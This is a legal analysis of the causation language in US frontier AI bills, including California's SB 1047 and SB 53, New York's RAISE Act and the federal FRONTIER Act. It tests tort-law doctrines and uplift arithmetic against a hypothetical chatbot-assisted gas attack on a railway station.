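# Causation tests in frontier AI laws, from "materially enabled" to "materially contribute"

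## Where a causal test sits in a frontier AI bill

Frontier AI bills place safety duties on the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the U.S. Congress have written several since 2024. Most of these bills describe a class of catastrophe, such as a chemical attack with many victims, and use a phrase that links the catastrophe to a model. In California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, the phrase was "caused or materially enabled." In the laws that states have enacted since 2025, it is "materially contribute." This causal test largely determines which dangers a developer has to test for and guard against.

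Suppose a man with some training in chemistry wants to release a toxic gas in a railway station, and has a supplier who asks no questions. Over several weeks he asks a chatbot a hundred or so questions. Most of the answers repeat textbook material, but one gets him past a step he had failed twice. He releases the gas and sixty people die. The chatbot played some part in this, but so did the supplier, the textbook and whoever taught him chemistry, and nobody proposes regulating chemistry teachers because of such a contribution. A causal test in a frontier AI bill specifies what must connect a model to deaths like these before the law concerns its developer.

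A legislature could require that the attack would have failed without the model or, less strictly, that the model's help was of some importance. Both tests come from tort law, under which injured people sue those who injured them, and a court interpreting an undefined causal phrase in an AI statute would probably start there.

### Four ideas from tort law

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a plaintiff blamed a defect in a car for two broken ankles. General Motors argued that the crash would have broken them anyway, which would mean the defect was not a but-for cause of the injury. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have instructed the jury on this point. The case appears in the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), one of the state's model jury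 instructions. In the gas attack, the but-for question is whether the man would have got past the difficult step some other way, perhaps on a third attempt or with a better library. A plaintiff has to show that he probably would not have. If the chances are even, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant.

The but-for test fails when either of two independent causes would have done the damage alone. If two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have burned it down alone, each person can truthfully say the house would have burned anyway. If an attacker got the same missing step from two chatbots, each chatbot's developer could make a similar argument.

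California's courts deal with this through the substantial factor test. A substantial factor is one that "a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm," provided the contribution is more than remote or trivial. In most cases the test gives the same result as but-for causation, and the Judicial Council of California offers judges an optional jury instruction sentence that says so. Judges leave the sentence out when each of several independent causes would have been enough to produce the harm. The standard example of the difficulty is a worker who falls ill after years around several manufacturers' asbestos products, when doctors cannot tell whose fibers were responsible. A strict but-for rule could leave that worker with nobody to sue, so California juries hear a special instruction for asbestos cancers.

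Courts have set a low bar for "substantial", so that even a very minor force counts if it actually helped cause the harm. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant also cannot avoid responsibility just because someone else contributed, so the supplier's guilt would not clear the chatbot's developer.

Foreseeability limits responsibility to the kinds of harm that a person in the defendant's position could reasonably have expected. A garage owner who leaves customers' cars unlocked with the keys inside can foresee that somebody will steal one, even without knowing who will do it or when. According to a decision in the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant need foresee only "the general character of the event or harm."

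A superseding cause is a later act, often another person's, that relieves the earlier actor of responsibility. If a stranger hides a bomb in one of the unlocked cars, the garage owner has a fair chance of escaping liability for the explosion, though not for an ordinary theft. The defendant must prove the superseding cause. When the later act is a crime, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires the defendant to show that the crime came after the defendant's own conduct, and that the defendant neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone was likely to exploit the situation in this way. For conduct that is wrongful but not a deliberate crime, No. 432 also requires that the act was highly unusual and that the harm was different in kind from what one would expect.

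Courts once treated almost any intervening crime as a superseding cause, one that cuts off liability for earlier negligence. A California appeal court said in 1979 that this rule had lost its "dogmatic rigidity," but another court still wrote in 1993 that a crime will ordinarily supersede earlier negligence. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort rules, a third person's act does not cut off the defendant's liability, even when it is a crime, if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If releasing a model was careless because terrorists might use it, the developer could hardly argue that a terrorist's use of it was a superseding cause.

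The defense also fits product cases badly. In *Collins v. Navistar* (2013), someone threw concrete at a truck, and the victim's side argued that its windshield was badly designed. The appeals court held that instruction No. 433 had wrongly given the manufacturer a complete defense. It made no sense to ask whether the thrower had taken advantage of the defect, because he had not chosen the truck for its windshield.

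### Three causal questions in SB 1047

A negligence suit is about whether the defendant's careless conduct caused the plaintiff's injury. The California Legislature's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), raised causal questions in its definition of the harm, in the developer's duty before release and in the condition for civil penalties.

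The bill passed the Assembly on August 28, 2024, and the Senate a day later. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, along with certain copies and modified versions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without regard to how risky their use was. In his veto message, he did not object to the causal wording, and New York's legislature adopted the same phrase the following year.

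In the definition, the question is whether a model could bring about the harm. The bill defined critical harm as any of four kinds of harm "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative":

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of loss from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be serious crimes for a person;
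- other grave harms of comparable severity.

Before releasing a model, a developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm." This test concerns the model's capability, which chemists could investigate by working with the model on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task and seeing whether it helped them complete the difficult steps.

Section 22603(c) barred a developer from making a model available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The Legislature did not define "unreasonable," but it listed considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these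 was conclusive. A developer could therefore lawfully release a model with a dangerous capability if the safeguards made misuse unlikely enough.

For civil penalties, the bill applied the causal test to the developer's violation rather than to the model. Under section 22606(a)(1), the Attorney General could recover a penalty for a violation that "causes death or bodily harm to another human," damages property or leads to its theft, or "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety." For a first violation, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later one, 30 percent. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million.

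Section 22606 was broader than the definition of critical harm because it required only a single injury, not mass casualties. It was narrower because the violation had to *cause* the injury, and the section does not use the words "materially enable". The Judicial Council of California similarly distinguishes culpable conduct from the other events that lead to an injury. If a plaintiff's alarm clock fails and she reaches a crossroads just in time for an accident, the failure is one of the events that led to the accident, but her claim does not rest on it. Likewise, a model can play a part in an attack even if the developer's violation did not.

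Suppose the chatbot's answer did materially enable the attack at the railway station. Its developer had tested whether the model would help with chemical weapons and had built safeguards as good as any competitor's, but the man got around them with a trick nobody had seen before. A critical harm has occurred, but the release may still not have carried an unreasonable risk. If it didn't, and the developer met its other duties, there is no violation to penalize.

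Suppose the same developer had skipped the annual outside audit that SB 1047 would have required from 2026. Skipping it would be a violation, but the sixty deaths would support a penalty only if the missing audit caused them, for instance because an auditor would have found the weakness and the developer would have fixed it. Otherwise the Attorney General would have to argue that the missing audit was itself an imminent threat to public safety, which seems a weak argument.

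Conversely, a developer can breach its duty without any critical harm occurring. If it learns from its own tests that the model supplies the missing step and releases it with no safeguards, it has very probably breached its duty, even if police arrest the man before he has made anything. Whether it owes a penalty depends on whether the release was an *imminent* threat, and a court could go either way on that. The Attorney General could seek an injunction regardless, because the bill attached no such condition to injunctions.

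SB 1047 could have penalized a developer even without any danger of catastrophe. The bill required reasonable cybersecurity around a model. If a developer neglected it and thieves took the model's weights (its numerical parameters), the violation would arguably have caused a theft of property. The developer would also have had to report the theft within 72 hours if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm," whether or not that harm occurred.

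### The bills and their status

SB 1047's successors require less of developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) analysis that runs through June 2026, concludes that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. California, New York and Illinois now have such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table takes the wording of California's SB 53 from the codified text on the legal database Counsel Stack. The federal row uses the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

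| Bill and version | Status in early December 2026 | Harm threshold | Causal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, final text of August 2024 | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Mass casualties; for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct, alternatively $500 million in damage | "caused or materially enabled" |
| RAISE Act, New York, as first passed in June 2025 | Signed December 2025, since amended | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "caused or materially enabled" |
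| SB 53, California, September 2025 | In force since January 2026 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "materially contribute" |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended in 2026 | Enacted | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "materially contribute" |
| FRONTIER Act, U.S. House, July 2026 text | Pending; update announced November 2026 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | "materially contribute" |

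Illinois's SB 315, now law, uses "catastrophic risk" and "materially contribute." Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, keeps "critical harm," the older term from SB 1047.

The thresholds matter as much as the causal phrases in a case like the railway station. Sixty deaths would exceed SB 53's threshold but not reach the hundred in New York's first version. SB 1047's definitions put no number on "mass casualties." The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the federal threshold as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, but the bill requires more than fifty, so an attack with exactly fifty victims would not qualify unless it caused enough property damage.

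The FRONTIER Act is the main federal proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released shortly after Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier bill (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and is listed as pending in the former (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In late August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven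 other AI measures had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The same day, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlined legislation that may compete with Trahan's bill, or at least accompany it. Both proposals have little time, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

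SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act bill also put the causal phrase in a different place from SB 1047. SB 1047 defined critical harm as a kind of event. The newer texts define catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to such an event. The definition therefore includes foreseeability, which tort courts apply after an injury, and a catastrophic risk can exist even if nobody has been hurt.

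The FRONTIER Act bill still separates capability, acceptable risk and actual harm. Large developers would have to assess whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. For the very largest developers, licensed outside organizations would judge whether the safeguards are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill covers actual harm in its definition of a critical safety incident, which includes "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk." After an attack like the one in the railway station, investigators would therefore have to work out whether the deaths came from the kind of risk the bill defines.

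## The counterfactual test in the early drafts of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. As introduced, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) targeted models that would make certain catastrophes much easier to cause. Deciding whether a model does this requires comparing the world with an imagined one that lacks such models, which is why lawyers and philosophers call the test counterfactual. The test was still in the bill when the Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1, but it was removed in an Assembly committee in June.

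### "Hazardous capability"

The March 20, 2024 version of SB 1047 defined a "hazardous capability" as "the capability of a covered model to be used to enable" any listed harm "in a way that would be significantly more difficult to cause" for somebody with no access to a covered model. The April 8 version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), has the same definition.

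The list of harms resembled the one in the final bill, but it explicitly included mass casualties only if they came from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and for crimes that a model commits on its own, the threshold was $500 million in damage. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and killed hundreds of people but did less than $500 million in damage could have qualified only under a catch-all for threats "of comparable severity."

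A model has a capability before anyone misuses it, so a developer could have had a hazardous model on its own servers without any attack or even a release. The definition also covered capabilities that appear only after outside experts fine-tune the model to bring them out.

The phrase "used to enable" implies a user. It fits a case where someone uses a model to help gas a railway station, but it fits poorly when a model commits crimes on its own, because there may be no user.

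The phrase "in a way" is ambiguous, and the drafters never said whether the comparison was about the harm itself or the harm done by a particular method. Suppose a man could not have made a poison gas without a chatbot, but could easily have bought a different poison and killed as many people with it. The chatbot made little difference to whether he could cause mass deaths with a chemical weapon, but a great deal of difference to whether he could cause them with that gas.

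"Significantly more difficult" is a lower bar than but-for causation, since it requires only that the attack would have been much harder without the model, not that it would have failed. The bill did not define "difficult," which might refer to time, money, training or the risk of failure, and it attached no number to "significantly." The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on April 2, did not discuss this phrase, but warned that the bill relied on reasonableness in so many places that it might be hard to interpret, and called for concrete benchmarks.

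Finally, the comparison assumed no access to "a covered model," which means any covered model, not just the one under examination. It therefore excluded every model above the bill's threshold but still allowed for libraries, search engines and smaller models.

### Putting numbers on the comparison

One way to make "more difficult" precise is to use the chance of success. Let p1 be the probability that an attempt succeeds when the attacker has the model, and p0 the probability when he does not. The bill contained no formulas, but people who try to measure counterfactual uplift can use any of these:

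- absolute uplift, p1 − p0, which gives the extra successes per attempt;
- relative uplift, p1 / p0, which gives the factor by which the chance of success grows;
- the share of successful attacks owed to the model, (p1 − p0) / p1.

Here are two cases, with 1,000 attempts in each.

| | 5% with the model, 2% without | 5% with the model, 4% without |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with the model | 50 | 50 |
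| Successes without it | 20 | 40 |
| Absolute uplift | 3 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Relative uplift | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| Share owed to the model | 30 of 50, or 60% | 10 of 50, or 20% |

Now suppose one of the fifty successful attacks has happened and a victim sues the developer. If the court knows only that the attacker had the model, its best estimate of the probability that he needed it is 60 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second. The plaintiff has to show that the attacker more likely than not needed the model, so this probability must be above one half. It equals (p1 − p0) / p1, which is greater than 1/2 exactly when p1 is greater than 2 × p0, so the model must have more than doubled the attacker's chances of success.

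Courts use this arithmetic in cases about drugs and toxic chemicals, where the evidence is often a study comparing people who were exposed to a substance with people who were not. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law required families who blamed the drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk. The rule matters most when the plaintiff has only statistics. A chat history showing that the man was stuck on a step for a month and got past it an hour after the chatbot's answer would be much better evidence than an average.

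The 60 percent figure also assumes that the two probabilities describe the same sort of attacker. If people who use chatbots are less skilled than people who don't, comparing the two groups will make the model look less useful than it is. An uplift trial can avoid this by assigning people to the two groups at random.

The formula also relies on the assumption that the model never ruins an attack that would have worked. Suppose ten of the twenty attackers who would have succeeded unaided fail because the model misleads them, and fifty attackers still succeed using it. Then only ten of those fifty would have succeeded anyway, so the model's share is 80 percent. When a model sometimes misleads attackers, the formula gives a minimum for its share.

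Another assumption is that the number of attempts stays the same. A model might lead people to attempt attacks they would otherwise have thought hopeless. If it doubles the attempts from 1,000 to 2,000, then at a 5 percent success rate there are 100 successful attacks, only 40 of which would have happened without the model. The share of successful attacks attributable to the model rises from 20 percent to 60 percent, although it is no more helpful to a given attacker than before.

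Averages can also hide who benefits. The 5 percent and 4 percent in the second case could come from a group of 100 experts and 900 beginners. Forty of the experts succeed with or without the model, while ten of the beginners succeed with it and none succeed without it. The model was then certainly necessary if the attacker is a beginner and certainly unnecessary if he is an expert, so the figure of 20 percent is wrong about both. A developer who relied on it would overlook the people whom the model makes dangerous.

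It is unclear whether "significantly more difficult" should be measured by the relative or the absolute increase in the chance of success. Suppose one model raises that chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and another raises it from 50 percent to 60 percent. The first model accounts for 90 percent of the successes among people who use it, and the second for about 17 percent, so a court that required a doubling of risk would hold only the first developer responsible. But per 100,000 attempts, the first model adds nine successes and the second adds 10,000.

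The doubling rule was designed for deciding who should pay for an injury that has already happened. A legislature that wants to prevent attacks has more reason to consider the absolute uplift multiplied by the likely number of attempts. On that view, even raising an attacker's chance of success from 4 percent to 5 percent could be significant, because it means one more mass-casualty attack for every hundred attempts. The March text would have allowed this reading, but it would equally have allowed a developer to argue that a model has not made an attack significantly easier if it barely changes the attacker's chances.

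### Hard cases

Suppose the man would have succeeded without the chatbot, but six months later. His chances of succeeding within a year are the same with or without it, so the uplift over that period is zero, but his chances within a month are very different. The phrase "more difficult" fits this case better than the probabilities do, because six months of extra work is a difficulty in the ordinary sense even if he eventually succeeds, though a week's delay probably isn't a significant difficulty.

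Delay also gives other people time to stop him. If the police have a 10 percent chance of catching him each month, he has about a 53 percent chance of lasting six months (0.9⁶). If he would succeed at once with the chatbot but need six months without it, the chatbot's share is 47 percent, the chance that he would be caught first. With a seven-month delay, it is 52 percent. A one-month difference could therefore decide a plaintiff's case, and no witness could estimate the delay that precisely with any confidence.

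A model may also save an attacker money without supplying any skill. Suppose a group with its own chemists uses a model to translate documents, compare suppliers and keep its accounts, and so spends $50,000 on an attack that would have cost $200,000. A rich group would have paid the difference and had about the same chance of success, but a poor one might have given up. The definition did not specify whose difficulty counted, or separate help with the weapon from help with office work. An extra $150,000 could well make an attack significantly more difficult. If savings like this count, any sufficiently useful model has a hazardous capability, which is very unlikely to have been the intention.

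The definition worked better when either of two models would have been enough. Suppose the man's chance of success is 5 percent with model A, model B or both, and 2 percent with neither. Removing only A leaves his chance at 5 percent, because he can use B, and the same is true of removing only B. Under a plain but-for test, both developers would therefore escape, as in the problem of the two fires. Neither would escape under SB 1047's early wording, because the comparison removed every covered model at once. The man's chance then falls to 2 percent, so both models have the capability. But if B were a smaller model below the bill's threshold, it would stay in the comparison and A would be cleared.

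### The positive safety determination

Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination," though it did not have to show that the model was hazardous or harmless in order to train it. To make the determination, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or comes close to having one, allowing a reasonable margin for safety and considering how people might modify the model later. It would then certify the determination, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

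A developer that could not make the determination had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry practice, and write a safety protocol with detailed tests. It could not begin training if an unreasonable risk remained that someone would use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. After training, it had to test the model, and it could make the determination then if the results were good enough.

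The determination required developers to show that a model lacked a hazardous capability, which no number of failed tests could prove. If 300 testers try a task with the model's help and all of them fail, the result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the chance of success is below about 1 percent. The next attacker may be better than the testers, or may think of a method they missed.

Moreover, this estimates only p1, whereas the definition depended on the gap between p1 and p0. A developer could rule out a significant gap by showing that the model was nearly useless for every harm on the list. Or it could show that attackers would do about as well without any covered model, but it would then be certifying to a state office that a mass-casualty attack was already easy. It would also need evidence about how often such attacks succeed, and they are too rare to give good statistics.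 Because of the word "reasonably", developers did not have to prove any of this with certainty, but the required safety margin made the test stricter, since a model could fail even if its gap fell somewhat short of significant.

The timing made this harder still, since developers had to consider the question before the model existed. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer must train the model to test it but could not train it until it had made the determination. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, since developers had only to determine *whether* they could make the determination, and if they could not, they could go ahead under the extra duties. The committee was right about the text, but it also expected that most developers would be unable to make the determination before training, so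 the exemption would have been of little use at the stage when they first had to consider it.

A developer could make the determination without the counterfactual comparison if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had a determination, and had no greater general capability. It could also measure its model against one below the bill's threshold that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities." This would have helped companies following a leader whose model had passed, but a company training the most capable model yet would have had nothing to measure it against.

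A developer that made the determination wrongly but in good faith still complied with the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. But it could not rely on a determination that ignored reasonably foreseeable risks. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or certain standards and testing bodies, had identified it by the time of release. One company's test results could therefore make another company's determination unreasonable.

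### The planned jury instructions

Under SB 1047, the Frontier Model Division was to write model jury instructions and submit them to the Judicial Council. In the March version, these were for "actions brought by individuals injured by a hazardous capability of a covered model." Jurors in such a case would have had to decide how difficult an attack would have been without covered models. The bill's enforcement section provided only for suits by the Attorney General, so the instructions were presumably meant for ordinary injury suits.

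On April 16 the California Legislature changed the subject of the instructions to violations of the developer's duties, and added that the Judicial Council could decline to adopt them. The Division was to consider five factors, four of which concerned the developer's care and were much like the considerations in the final bill. The remaining factor, which was causal, was whether the developer had followed its protocol and how far doing so "might plausibly have avoided causing a particular harm."

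"Might plausibly" is much weaker than "more likely than not." Jurors would also make a different comparison from the one in the definition of hazardous capability. They would consider what would have happened if the developer had followed its own rules, rather than if the attacker had had no covered model. In the railway station case, they might find that the attack would have been far harder without a chatbot, but that the developer's lapse made no difference because the man's trick would have beaten the protocol anyway. None of the five factors defined "significantly."

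### From the comparison to "caused or enabled"

The wording changed in several steps between March and June.

| Version | Finding that spared a developer most duties | Causal wording |
|---|---|---|
| March 20 and April 8, 2024 | "positive safety determination" | Significantly harder "without access to a covered model" |
| April 16 | "limited duty exemption" | The same |
| June 5 | "limited duty exemption," on "reasonable assurance" | Significantly harder without a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption" |
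| Committee proposal, June 18 | None | Harms "caused or enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative" |

The April change was mostly to the name, although developers now "may," rather than "shall," consider before training whether a model qualified. In June the California Legislature eased the burden of proof. Instead of excluding the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or would come close to having one, a developer had to give reasonable assurance that it did not and would not. Under the bill, reasonable assurance did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty."

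The June 5 text also changed the comparison by treating covered models that qualified for an exemption as still available in the hypothetical case. This helped with the group that used a model for its accounts and translations, because the model's help no longer counted if a harmless exempt model would have done that work equally well. But it made the definition circular, since whether a model had a hazardous capability depended on which models qualified for an exemption, which in turn depended on which models had a hazardous capability.

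The text allows two answers for models A and B. If neither qualifies, the imagined world lacks both, and the attack is harder there. Both models are then hazardous, so neither qualifies. If both qualify, the imagined world contains both, and the attack is no harder there. Neither model is then hazardous, so both qualify. A court would surely have chosen the first answer, because the second would exempt any model, however dangerous, but it would have had to rely on the bill's purpose to do so.

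This version lasted about two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a June 18 hearing, that the comparison created too broad an exemption. For example, the committee wrote, the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife. According to Wiener and the sponsors, the comparison was meant only to exclude information that a model could provide but that people could easily find elsewhere.

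The example is less decisive than it looks. The relevant harm on the list was damage by an AI model acting on its own, which nobody can cause with a knife, and a stabbing spree would fall far short of $500 million in damage. The committee's objection works only if the harm is described more generally, as people being stabbed, which the ambiguous words "in a way" allowed. Under that description, the objection is serious. If an autonomous system wrecked a power grid that its owner could have wrecked almost as easily, the comparison would exclude the damage, even though nobody would doubt that the system caused it. The comparison suited models that advise attackers much better than models that act on their own.

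The committee therefore replaced the comparison with "caused or enabled" and added a narrower exclusion for harm from publicly accessible information. It admitted the exclusion was imperfect, and Wiener promised to keep working on it.

The committee also abolished the limited duty exemption. It accepted the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about assessing a model before it exists, and argued that it made little sense to exempt some models entirely when the bill assumed that all models above a certain size were inherently risky. Every developer of a covered model would now have to assess the model's risks. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the removal for making the bill more costly without improving safety. The exemption had at least concentrated the heavier duties on models that might do serious harm, but proving the negative was so hard that probably few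 developers of the largest models could honestly have used it.

Wiener accepted the amendments at the hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists an amended version dated June 20.

The amendments reworded the causal test and moved it. In the earlier text, the comparison described a capability, and the release rule concerned an individual who might use that capability "to cause a critical harm." In the committee's text, the model itself could "cause or enable a critical harm," and the causal phrase was part of the definition of the harm. The drafting was still inconsistent, because developers had to assess only whether a model was capable of "causing" a critical harm, although the definition already included harms that a model had enabled.

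The new wording also set no minimum for how much a model had to help. Under the March text, the attack had to be significantly harder without the model. Under the June proposal, someone could argue that a chatbot "enabled" the gas attack by translating the label on a drum of chemicals, provided the translation was not already public. The August amendments added the word "materially," which might exclude such slight help. Part of the old comparison came back with it. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, published by the bill's supporters on its campaign website, explains that a developer would not have materially enabled a harm if access to its model had not helped the attacker.

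## What “caused or materially enabled” means

The final text of SB 1047 defined critical harm as any of four harms "caused or materially enabled by a covered model or covered model derivative." The California Legislature defined fifteen terms in the same section, including "person" and "model weight," but did not define "caused" or "materially enabled." For two of the four harms, it also described the role the model must play.

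| Harm | Scale | The model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | Only the causal phrase applies |
| Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | The model conducts the attack or provides "precise instructions" for it |
| Conduct by an AI model with limited human oversight | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | The model does something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it, or solicits or aids such a crime |
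| Other grave harms to public safety and security | Comparable severity | Only the causal phrase applies |

The phrase therefore matters most for weapons. A model that picks the target of a cyberattack or writes the ransom note has not given precise instructions for the attack, however useful its help was. The bill does not require precise instructions for a gas attack, so only the words "caused or materially enabled" distinguish a chatbot that supplies a missing step from one that translates the label on a drum of chemicals.

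### What each word adds

In the simplest case, a model causes harm by doing the damage itself, as when an autonomous system shuts down a power grid. The word has a wider meaning in tort law, where a garage owner who leaves a car unlocked can be a cause of its theft even though someone else drove it away. If "caused" had this wider meaning in SB 1047, it would already cover most ways a model can help an attacker, and "enabled" would add little. Courts generally avoid readings that make a word redundant, so they would probably have applied "caused" to what a model does and "enabled" to what a person does with its help. The cyberattack item makes the same distinction between conducting an attack and providing instructions for one.

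"Enabled" can mean "made possible" or only "made easier". A ladder enables a burglar to reach a window he could not otherwise reach. People also say that online banking enables fraud, although there was plenty of fraud before it. Under the strict meaning, the chatbot enabled the gas attack only if the man could not have carried it out without the chatbot, while under the loose meaning it is enough that the chatbot made the attack somewhat easier.

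"Materially" sets a minimum, but lawyers use the word for two different thresholds. It can mean "more than trivially," as in some English injury cases, or "importantly," as in securities law, where a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Supplying the step the man had twice failed at meets both thresholds, translating the label meets neither, and help that saves him an afternoon might meet only the lower one.

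"Materially" also modifies only "enabled," so a model can have caused a critical harm even if its part was small. A court applying California's usual test would still disregard a trivial part.

### When "materially" entered the bill

The committee's June 2024 proposal had only "caused or enabled." The European Audiovisual Observatory summarized a version from about that time, in which developers had to give reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling" critical harm. The matching clause in the final bill has "causing or materially enabling." The full phrase appears in the sponsors' August 15 overview, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows it in the August 22 text. The Legislature most likely added "materially" on August 19, in its first amendments after the overview came out.

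It did not add "materially" everywhere. Before training, a developer had to write a procedure for testing whether its model posed an unreasonable risk of "causing or enabling a critical harm," but the rule against releasing a dangerous model used "cause or materially enable."

The difference could matter when an attacker uses two models. If the man gets his missing step from one company's model and has another company's model translate the label, the attack is a critical harm because the first model materially enabled it. The second model did not materially enable anything, so the risk of such help would not stop its developer from releasing it. But the second model arguably enabled a critical harm, so its developer's testing procedure would have to cover help that slight.

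This was probably an oversight. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes the bill after the August amendments, also leaves "materially" out of its definition of critical harm. A court could have reconciled the clauses by deciding that a risk of only slight help is not unreasonable.

### Neighboring tests

Since the bill does not define the phrase, a court would have compared it with causal tests it already knew. The strictest candidate is but-for cause, which the bill's supporters favor in their summary. They write that judges would often consider whether the attacker could "have just caused the harm anyway." They apply this test to the exclusion for harms that the developer did not enable, but the exclusion uses the same causal phrase as the definition.

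California's substantial factor test differs from it mainly when either of two causes would have been enough.

A looser test, called material contribution, comes from British law. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker fell ill after breathing silica dust from two kinds of machine, and his employer was at fault only for the dust from one of them. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the employer liable without proof that the man would have stayed healthy breathing only the other dust. A contribution counted as material if it was more than negligible.

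The three tests come apart in cases like these:

| What the chatbot did | But-for cause | Substantial factor (California) | Material contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied a step the man would probably never have found | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supplied a step that another company's chatbot also gave him | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saved him two weeks of trial and error before an attack he had fixed for a certain day and would have been ready for anyway | No | Probably not | Probably |
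| Translated a label that he could have looked up | No | No | No |

Tort law also makes people liable for helping a wrongdoer if they knowingly give "substantial assistance." The phrase sounds close to "materially enabled," but the U.S. Supreme Court has interpreted it in a way that would protect almost any AI developer.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal antiterrorism law. They argued that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user, and the family had not connected the companies' services closely enough to the attack. The Court also worried that a looser rule would make ordinary merchants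 liable whenever a customer misused their goods.

The Court applied similar reasoning in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun makers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court, again unanimous, held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged aiding and abetting. A company does not aid and abet a crime merely by knowing that some of its products will reach criminals and failing to do all it could to prevent this.

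Under this test, the chatbot's developer would escape liability in all four cases in the table, unless it had knowingly taken part in the man's plan. But SB 1047 did not require the developer to have known anything for a harm to count as critical.

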